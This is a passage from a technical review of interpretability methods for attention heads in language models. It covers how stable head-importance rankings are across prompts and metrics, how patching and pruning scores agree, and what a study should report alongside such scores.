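| Resampling the same prompts with replacement, 100 times | 0.561 | 72% |
| New prompts from the same kind of source | 0.790 | 88% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% |

Resampling changed the circuits most, which is surprising because two new sets of prompts should differ about as much as two resampled sets of the same size. Differences in dataset size or task mix might explain the gap, and the paraphrasing row leaves out the verb task.

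The search's settings had an even larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search that differed in how they estimated effects, combined them over examples and replaced the removed values. On the task of completing a sentence with a later year, one version's circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the most typical of the seven circuits. On name completion, the lowest index was 0.071.

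These low values partly reflect how small the circuits were. The name-completion circuits had between 3 and 12 connections, so replacing one or two changes the index a lot. These circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of the prompts, so some of the instability is variation among circuits that don't work. The year task is stronger evidence of instability because most of its circuits differed from the model on only about 20% of prompts.

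Estimating each effect more accurately can reduce the instability. Integrated gradients usually gives equal weight to the slope at each step along the path between two inputs. Wu and colleagues instead weight each slope by how much the component's value changes in that step. Suppose the value rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, and the slopes are 1 and 5. Equal weights give an effect of 3, and the new weights give 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Circuits found on different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped more with the new method than with the old one, or about as much.

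A few hundred examples can be enough to score whole heads. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) used 500 examples to score how much each head matters for retrieval on a music-recommendation task, and repeated the scoring on random subsets.

| Examples | Jaccard index of the top 5% of heads | Spearman correlation with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
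| 100 | 0.933 | 0.964 |
| 200 | 0.933 | 0.979 |
| 300 | 0.956 | 0.989 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.995 |

Because the subsets are drawn from the same 500 examples, their scores would correlate with the full set's even if the scores were pure noise. The correlation would be about √(n/500) for a subset of n examples, or 0.45 for 100 examples and 0.89 for 400. The result for 100 examples is therefore stronger evidence that the scores are stable than the result for 400. In a separate test with 1,000 resampled datasets, 96.6% of the top heads stayed in the top 5% in at least 900 of the datasets. These results are for one score on one task, so they are little evidence about a task with many different templates.

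Pruning may need even fewer examples. Choi and colleagues tested HIES, which combines the gate-gradient score with attention entropy, on calibration sets of 1 to 1,024 examples. Accuracy improved little once the set was larger than a few examples, and their main results use 32. With half of BERT's heads removed on the grammar task, the standard deviation of accuracy was about three times as large for the gradient score as for HIES. But accuracy can be stable even when the ranking isn't, because deleting either of two interchangeable heads gives the same accuracy.

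### Why probability can miss a harmful head

Zhang and Nanda compared metrics for activation patching on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. They patched each head's output from the clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one and measured the change in three ways:

- Probability: the probability of the right name after patching, minus its probability before.
- Logit difference: the rise in the right name's lead over the wrong one, divided by the total gap in that lead between the clean and corrupted runs.
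- KL divergence: how much closer patching brings all the model's predictions to those on the clean prompt.

They counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's.

After a swap of names, the probability metric found only one of the two heads that push down the right name. Copying in the clean output of such a head should lower the name's probability, but the swap had already reduced it to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The average effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so a head counted as harmful only if its effect was below 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. This required bringing the probability below 0.003. The undetected head, L11H10, had an effect of −0.022.

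This effect is not small. If the averages are treated as a single prompt, the drop in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 is a fall of about 1.3 logits relative to all other answers, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 21%. The probability starts so close to zero that it has little room to fall, as was the case for accuracy on Huang's additions.

Two other versions of the test support this explanation. Corrupting the prompt with random noise left the correct name with a probability of 0.13, and the probability metric detected both harmful heads. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones lowered the probability to 0.0005, and the metric detected neither head. Logit difference could still detect them because a logit has no lower limit.

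Logit difference also misses heads that raise both names equally. A head that adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" leaves the difference unchanged, although it can make "Mary" much more probable by taking probability from words that aren't names. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between names, but not for studying why it outputs a name at all. KL divergence covers all possible next words and detected both harmful heads, and Zhang and Nanda consider it reasonable for finding circuits.

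No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat this comparison on attention heads in a larger model. The closest is *Weight Patching* (2026), which located the heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for a task about capitals. KL divergence and a measure of similarity between internal vectors highlighted the same heads. The paper compares heatmaps for one task and doesn't test probability or logit difference, so it doesn't show whether Zhang and Nanda's results hold in newer models.

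Dividing by the total effect, as Zhang and Nanda do for logit difference, can also distort scores if done on each prompt before averaging. Suppose the total effect is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and a head's effects are 2 and 0.2. The two ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, but the ratio of the totals is 2.2 / 4.1 = 0.54. Wu and colleagues traced extreme circuit scores to prompts like the second, where the model's own effect is small. Averaging the effects before dividing avoids the problem.

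### Random noise or swapped names

How a researcher corrupts the prompt can also change which heads score as important. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a name for another with adding large random numbers to the name's vector. With the random numbers, one early head looked harmful, although earlier work had found that the head helps the model notice the repeated name.

Noise may disrupt how the model works, in addition to removing information. In the intact model, the name movers gave the right name 58% of their attention on average. After a swap, their attention followed the same pattern with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that control the name movers fully recovered the logit difference after a swap (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

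Changing the amount of noise can also change which connections are selected. Méloux and colleagues varied it between 0.01 and 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the overlap of selected connections was least consistent around 0.2.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible, but the results depend on which words are swapped. When they changed only the second "John" in the prompt about John and Mary, patching found at most one of the three name movers, whether they measured probability or logit difference. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the test found all three. Changing the second "John" mainly tests how the model detects the repeated name, while changing the first two names tests where it processes the names themselves. They advise trying several swaps.

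### What to report with a score

A ranking is reusable only if another researcher can tell whether it applies to their own model and question. That requires four pieces of information:

- Data: the task, the prompts or the program that generates them, the templates, and any training on the task before scoring. For patching, it also includes how the second prompt differs from the first.
- Metric: the exact formula, including its sign and any normalisation, and its average value in the intact model and in the corrupted run. With those averages, readers can check whether the metric was near a floor or ceiling.
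- Sample size: the number of examples and the number of templates. A thousand prompts from one template cover only one wording.
- Spread: how much each head's score and the list of top heads change when the examples change.

Measuring the spread takes almost no extra compute if the program saves each head's score on each example. For 5,120 heads and 500 examples, that is 2.56 million numbers, or about 10 MB. The researcher can then estimate the spread without running the model again:

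1. Draw 500 examples at random from the 500, allowing repeats.
2. Average each head's saved scores over the drawn examples and rank the heads.
3. Repeat at least 100 times, the minimum that Méloux and colleagues suggest.
4. Report the range that contains 95% of each head's averages, and the average Jaccard index between the lists of top heads.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8. Two lists of ten heads would need to share about nine to exceed this threshold, since sharing nine gives 9/11 = 0.82 and sharing eight gives 8/12 = 0.67.

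Agreement has to be measured between individual heads, because the overall distribution of scores can be stable when the ranking is not. Nam and colleagues report an average correlation of 99.2% between the gate scores of different Llama 3 models on the same task. These models have different numbers of heads, so the correlation is presumably between distributions of scores, not between matching heads. Yet few heads kept the same label in all ten fits of one model, as described earlier.

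Each fit of learned gates produces one set for the whole dataset, so a researcher can't estimate their spread from saved scores and has to refit them with new seeds and new samples. For any method, resampling individual prompts understates the uncertainty about new wordings. If a dataset has 20 templates, resampling whole templates gives a better estimate of how the ranking would change on a new one.

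## How far the rankings agree

Researchers test whether two scores agree either by correlating them head by head or by removing heads in the order each score gives and comparing the damage. Two scores can agree on one test but not the other, so whether their rankings agree depends on the test used.

### Correlation and removal

A rank correlation depends on the position of every head, but a removal test depends only on which heads are missing each time the model is measured. Suppose two scores put the same 50 of a model's 100 heads in the bottom half and order the heads within each half at random. Their Spearman correlation is only about 0.75, yet deleting the bottom half by either score gives the same model.

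Removal tests can also start from either end of a ranking. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first tests whether a score identifies dispensable heads, which matters for pruning, while removing the highest-scoring heads first tests whether it identifies important ones. Kadem and Zheng describe a 2020 definition of a faithful explanation that includes both checks, called sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They point out that the definition assumes the effect of removing one component does not depend on whether another is present, an assumption that often fails in neural networks.

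In the four-head example, learned gates close in the order D, A, C, B (or with A and B swapped). This order has a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the leave-one-out effects, but it works better than the leave-one-out ranking for removing heads one by one, starting with the lowest-ranked.

| Heads removed | Leave-one-out order | Performance | Gate order | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 6 | D | 6 |
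| 2 | D, A | 6 | D, A | 6 |
| 3 | D, A, B | 2 | D, A, C | 4 |

A ranking that matched the leave-one-out effects perfectly would do worse in this comparison, because its third removal deletes the only remaining copy of what A and B both do. Leave-one-out effects are exact for one removal but can be misleading after that, so a low correlation with them isn't evidence that a score is bad for pruning.

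### Three measures of one comparison

On Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.983 between activation patching and attribution patching. The two methods' top-20 lists shared 95% of their heads, their top-50 lists 90%, and their top-150 lists 91%. But the Spearman correlation over all 5,120 heads was only 0.60.

These figures are compatible because a few heads have large effects and most have almost none. Six invented heads show the same pattern:

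| Head | Exact effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.3 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99 because the two large effects dominate it. The top-2 overlap is 100%. The Spearman correlation is 0.43 because the estimate ranks the four heads with small effects in reverse order.

The order of the low-scoring heads in Llama-3.1-70B is not pure noise, though. If the two methods had picked the same top 150 heads and ordered all the others at random, the Spearman correlation would have been only about 0.09. It was 0.60, so the two rankings of the other 4,970 heads must have had a correlation of roughly 0.56.

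A Spearman correlation of 0.60 is too low to treat the two lists as interchangeable for pruning. If the two sets of ranks are related like those of two jointly normal variables, the bottom halves of the lists share about 71% of their heads, compared with 50% by chance. Under the same assumption, this correlation corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.42, towards the low end of the 0.35 to 0.72 that Zhang and Wang measured for attribution patching in other models.

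Pinier and colleagues conclude that attribution patching is good enough for selecting the top heads but that the complete rankings are not interchangeable. They checked this on one model and relied on attribution patching for the other 16 in their study.

### Removing the top heads from 17 models

The study mainly tested whether the heads whose outputs resemble human brain activity are also the ones a model needs. Each model had to complete sequences such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B, with words or symbols in place of the letters. The sequences followed eight patterns, and each prompt included three solved examples. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Phi families, plus a DeepSeek model derived from Llama.

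Pinier and colleagues ranked the heads in five ways:

- The patching score estimates how much the probability of the right answer rises when the head's average output on intact prompts replaces its output on a prompt with a scrambled pattern.
- The concept score measures how closely the similarities between a head's outputs follow the underlying pattern, across English words, German words and symbols.
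- The brain score compares how different the eight patterns are from one another in the head's outputs and in EEG recordings of people doing the task.
- The repetition score measures how closely a head's attention matches a template that favours repeated symbols.
- The novelty score does the same with a template that favours the symbol that appears only once.

The two attention templates came from grouping the 20 heads with the highest brain scores in Llama-3.1-70B.

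Brain scores were almost unrelated to patching scores. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.017 over the 17 models and ranged from −0.017 to 0.077. The correlation between brain scores and concept scores averaged 0.10. It was positive in every Llama model and every base Qwen model, but negative in Phi-4 and the instruction-tuned Qwen models.

Noise in the brain score could account for some of this, because noise lowers a score's correlation with any other score. Eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare, and a correlation over 28 independent values has a standard error of about 0.19. Among 5,120 heads, about seven would score above 0.58 by chance. The real number is probably higher, because the 28 values are not independent.

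For the removal test, the researchers set heads to zero in order from the top of each ranking and measured accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions. They compared this with the average accuracy after removing the same number of heads in five random orders.

| Heads ranked by | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
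| Concept | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Repetition | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Novelty | 0.3 points at most | – |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, or 2.4% of the total, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. Removing 800 lowered it to zero. This is good evidence for the patching score, because the scores came from restoring heads on open-ended prompts, while the accuracy drop came from deleting heads on multiple-choice questions.

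The averages understate the effect in models that could barely do the task. The two smallest Qwen models started at 25% and 29.5%, so they could not lose 43 points.

Brain scores had almost no correlation with patching scores, yet removing heads in order of brain score did more damage than random removal in 15 of the 17 models, averaged over the first 30% of heads. Brain scores may be higher for heads that matter only in combination, which patching one head at a time would miss. Or they may be higher in layers where any removal does more harm. The comparison did not rule this out, because the random sets had the same number of heads but not the same spread over layers.

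The study's results for novelty heads suggest that layers matter a lot. Removing heads by novelty score usually hurt accuracy less than removing random heads, with a gap of 14 points when 30% of heads were removed. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads with the highest novelty scores lowered accuracy by 8 points. In a separate test, Pinier and colleagues removed only 130 novelty heads, chosen to match the layers of 130 repetition heads as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 15 points, compared with 5.5 for the repetition heads. The small losses from removing heads by novelty score therefore apply to the heads at the top of that ranking, not to novelty heads in general.

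Removing the heads with the highest novelty scores did less damage than the median random removal on seven of eight other tests in Llama-3.1-70B, and about as much on the eighth. The tests included recalling a sentence from a long text and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Attribution patching, run separately for each test, found heads whose removal hurt performance sharply.

Attention patterns were a poor guide to which heads the model needed and which it could do without. In all 17 models, novelty heads attended to roughly the same symbols that people looked at, with an average correlation of 0.373. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol these heads attended to is also the answer, and the heads with the highest patching scores attended to it too.

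### Early pruning contests

The best-known removal tests of these rankings delete the lowest-scoring heads first. In 2019, Michel and colleagues pruned a translation model and BERT this way, removing 10% of the heads at a time, once in the order of the gate-gradient score and once in the order of the leave-one-out effects. The gradient order was faster to compute and preserved more performance.

This result is surprising because the gate-gradient score only approximates the effect of removing a head. The leave-one-out order also had an advantage, because Michel and colleagues measured its effects on the same data they used to evaluate the pruned models, while the gradient scores came from other data.

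Several explanations are plausible. Few of the translation model's encoder heads had a significant effect on BLEU when removed alone, so the order of the others was mostly noise. The gradient score uses the loss, which responds to smaller changes than BLEU or accuracy. Normalising the gradient scores within each layer may also have helped by spreading the deletions more evenly across layers. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

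Removing heads can show which scoring method ranks them better only if some heads matter more than others. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning experiment at different points in the training of a smaller German-to-English model. After one or two passes over the training data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, whatever their scores. From the tenth pass onwards, the model kept 85% to 90% of its BLEU score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

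Hao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on BERT, using 200 examples from each of four datasets. They tested three scores: integrated gradients on the attention weights, the gate-gradient score, and the change in accuracy when one head is removed. The accuracy change did much worse than the other two, which may be due to the small sample. With 200 examples, accuracy moves in steps of half a percentage point, so heads with smaller effects are likely to tie at zero. A leave-one-out score based on the loss could have done better.

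They also ranked heads by average attention weight, and removing heads in that order changed performance much less than removing them in the order given by integrated gradients. It is unclear what they averaged. A plain average over all pairs of tokens would be the same for every head, because each token's attention weights add up to 1.

Trained gates beat the gradient score in two studies. McCarley, Chakravarti and Sil (2019), in *Structured Pruning of BERT-based Question Answering Models*, compared four ways of setting the gates, including random choice, the gate-gradient score and hard-concrete gates trained with the model's weights frozen. Performance collapsed quickly with random gates, the gradient score did better, and the trained gates did best. In BERT-large, closing 44.3% of the heads with trained gates lowered F1 from 84.6 to 84.2.

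Li and colleagues, who developed differentiable subset pruning, compared their gates with the gradient score on BERT and a translation model. They gave each method one extra pass over the training data and kept the weights frozen.

| Study | Model and task | Heads left | Result by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | BERT, language inference | 10% | Integrated gradients about 60% accuracy, gradient about 40% |
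| McCarley and colleagues | BERT-base, question answering | 52% | Trained gates within 5 points of the intact model's F1 of 75.0 |
| Li and colleagues | BERT, language inference | 24 of 144 | Trained gates above 70% accuracy, gradient below 50% |
| Li and colleagues | Translation model | 24 of 72 | Trained gates above 20 BLEU, gradient about 0 |

Language inference has three possible answers, so guessing gives about 33% and the gradient score's 40% is close to failure. Two research groups got consistent results for the gradient score on this task. Li and colleagues recomputed the gradient scores at intervals as they removed heads, so outdated scores can't explain all of the gap.

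Trained gates have an advantage in these comparisons because their training minimises the loss of a model with some heads missing, which is nearly what the comparisons measure, while the gradient score describes the intact model. The results are strong evidence that trained gates find better sets of heads to keep, but weaker evidence about which individual heads matter, since the gates would also do better by keeping one head from every redundant pair, as in the four-head example.

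Li and colleagues found that when the model's weights were also trained during pruning, subset pruning and the hard-concrete gates of Voita and colleagues performed nearly equally well until fewer than a sixth of the heads remained. The choice of heads seems to matter less when the remaining heads can learn new functions.

The two studies of trained gates agreed about which layers keep their heads. On a question-answering task, McCarley and colleagues found that the middle layers of BERT kept more heads than those near the input or output. On language inference, Li and colleagues found that layers 3 to 7 mostly survived and layers 10 to 12 lost their heads first. Neither study compared its final set of heads with the other's, so the individual heads may differ.

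Most later comparisons also use the gradient score as the baseline. On average, HIES and Shapley values outperform it by less than 2 points, far less than the gap between the gradient score and trained gates when few heads remain.

### Removing heads one at a time or together

Two rankings based on removal can also disagree. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared heads chosen singly with heads chosen jointly in five Qwen and Gemma models, each with 128 to 1,152 candidate heads. The models had to copy a website's domain name or IP address from a short record in the prompt.

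The single method removed one head at a time and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. It then applied activation patching to the 50 heads with the largest drops. It kept the 20 with the largest patching effects among those whose removal hurt this task more than it hurt three control tasks.

The joint method built up a set step by step:

1. Take the 30 heads with the largest drops when removed alone.
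2. Remove the head whose loss hurts most.
3. With that head still missing, find which remaining head does the most additional damage, and remove it too.
4. Repeat until the next head adds less than 5% of the first head's damage, or until ten heads are gone.

The two sets shared 3 to 5 heads in each model, with a Jaccard index between 0.12 and 0.20, but removing either set did about the same damage. Kadir and colleagues conclude that the methods detect the same causal signal even though they rank different heads as the most responsible.

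The Jaccard index exaggerates the disagreement, because a set of 10 and a set of 20 can't score above 0.5. But within the shortlist of 50 heads, the two methods overlap no more than expected by chance. Twenty heads drawn at random from the shortlist would share four, on average, with any ten heads on it. The agreement between the methods seems to come almost entirely from the shortlist, which both took from the same single-head removals.

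The two experiments also differed in more than whether heads were removed singly or jointly. The single set had to pass patching and control tests, and the joint search used a different, smaller sample of prompts. Each experiment ran only once per model.

The joint search can also miss the redundancy it is meant to find. In the four-head example, it would remove C first. Removing A or B next would do no further damage, so the search would stop without finding either. It can find a backup head only after removing the head it replaces, and only if the backup is among the 30 heads with the largest individual effects, which it may not be.

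Kadir and colleagues also ranked the individual numbers in the selected heads' outputs, both by the damage from setting each one to zero and by how well each one distinguished retrieval prompts from others. The two rankings had the same top number in only one of the five models. In three others, the top numbers were different but came from the same head, although one of those models had only one head to choose from. In the fifth, they came from different heads.

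### Four tests of what a head does

Two scores can agree that a head matters without showing what it does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied four tests to heads in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

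Quirke first removed each head and measured how much more the removal hurt one type of prompt than any other. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and prompt type, removing the top five heads together had an effect clearly specific to that type. The prompt types included factual questions as a control.

A regression over random sets of heads, similar to the method of Bair and colleagues, recovered the dominant head for arithmetic in Qwen and the top head for digits in Llama, but not every head in the top-five sets. Quirke first used 256 random sets of 32 heads, then 1,024 sets of 8 to reduce the general damage from removing many heads at once.

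The selected heads then went through further tests. Time arithmetic in Qwen was a promising case:

| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Does removing the top five heads hurt this task in particular? | Yes: a loss of 1.875 nats, against at most 0.486 on other tasks |
| Decodability | Can a simple classifier identify the task from the heads' outputs? | Yes: 77% to 91% accuracy for Qwen's top-five sets |
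| Repair | Does restoring the leading head's own output on the prompt undo the damage from removing it? | Yes: 82% of it |
| Transfer | Does copying that output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt make the model add? | No |

The transfer test showed that the head was carrying something general about the prompt, not the instruction to add. Copying the head's output from the addition prompt raised the log-probability of that prompt's answer by 1.209, but copying it from another prompt with the same operation as the target raised the log-probability of the same answer by 1.338.

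All eight heads or sets of heads that passed the repair test on the prompt failed the transfer test. In some cases the transfer had no effect, in others it made the answer less likely, and in the rest a control had a similar effect. A head can therefore rank at the top for necessity but get almost no credit in a ranking by transferable content.

A failed transfer doesn't prove that a head lacks the information. Quirke checked the method with a vector already known to carry a task. Adding it raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt had no clear instruction, but had no effect when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a tiny model trained to add and subtract, the method could override the instruction in one of three training runs and was inconclusive in the other two. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and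 computation, with 25 items per kind of prompt.

### Published comparisons

The table below brings together the comparisons between scores, including several from earlier sections. The largest gap is the most basic comparison, the correlation between the gate-gradient score and leave-one-out effects across the heads of a language model. Pruning experiments ranked the two scores by their pruning results, and attribution patching is a related estimate, but neither gives this correlation.

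Kadem and Zheng describe a 2019 experiment by Serrano and Smith that found a weak correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance. The experiment compared the importance of input tokens, so it doesn't measure agreement between rankings of heads.

Correlations, overlaps and pruning results are on different scales, so values in different rows are not directly comparable. "No figure found" means that no published value turned up for the pair, though someone may have computed one.

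| Scores compared | Model | Measure | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution and activation patching | Llama-3.1-70B | Pearson; Spearman; top-20 overlap | 0.983; 0.60; 95% | Pinier and colleagues |
| Attribution and activation patching | Several, from Pythia-410M to Gemma-2-2B | Kendall's τ | 0.35 to 0.72 | Zhang and Wang |
| Brain score and patching score | 17 models | Average Spearman | 0.017 | Pinier and colleagues |
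| Brain score and concept score | 17 models | Average Spearman | 0.10 | Pinier and colleagues |
| Zero and counterfactual ablation | GPT-2 small | Rank correlation, including feed-forward layers | 0.590 | Li and Janson |
| Mean and counterfactual ablation | GPT-2 small | Rank correlation, including feed-forward layers | 0.825 | Li and Janson |
| Logit projection (LOCOS) and activation patching | Qwen3-8B | Top-10 overlap | 20% | *Logit-Contribution Scoring* |
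| Text-copying attention and zero ablation | Gemma 4 31B, one layer | Spearman | −0.37 | Bektursun |
| Single removal with filters and greedy joint removal | Five Qwen and Gemma models | Jaccard index | 0.12 to 0.20 | Kadir and colleagues |
| Single removal and regression over random sets | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Heads confirmed | Some of the top five | Quirke |
| Gate-gradient score and leave-one-out effect | BERT and a translation model | Pruning | Gradient order better | Michel and colleagues |
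| Gate-gradient score and trained gates | BERT, 24 of 144 heads left | Accuracy after pruning | Below 50%; above 70% | Li and colleagues |
| Gate-gradient score and Shapley value | XLM-R Base | Average accuracy advantage in pruning | 0.6 points for Shapley | Held and Yang |
| Gate-gradient score and leave-one-out effect | – | Correlation over all heads | No figure found | – |
| Attention entropy and leave-one-out effect | – | Correlation over all heads | No figure found | – |
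| Output norm and leave-one-out effect | – | Correlation over all heads | No figure found | – |
| Trained gates and Shapley value | – | Any | No figure found | – |
| Zero and mean ablation, compared directly | – | Correlation over all heads | No figure found | – |
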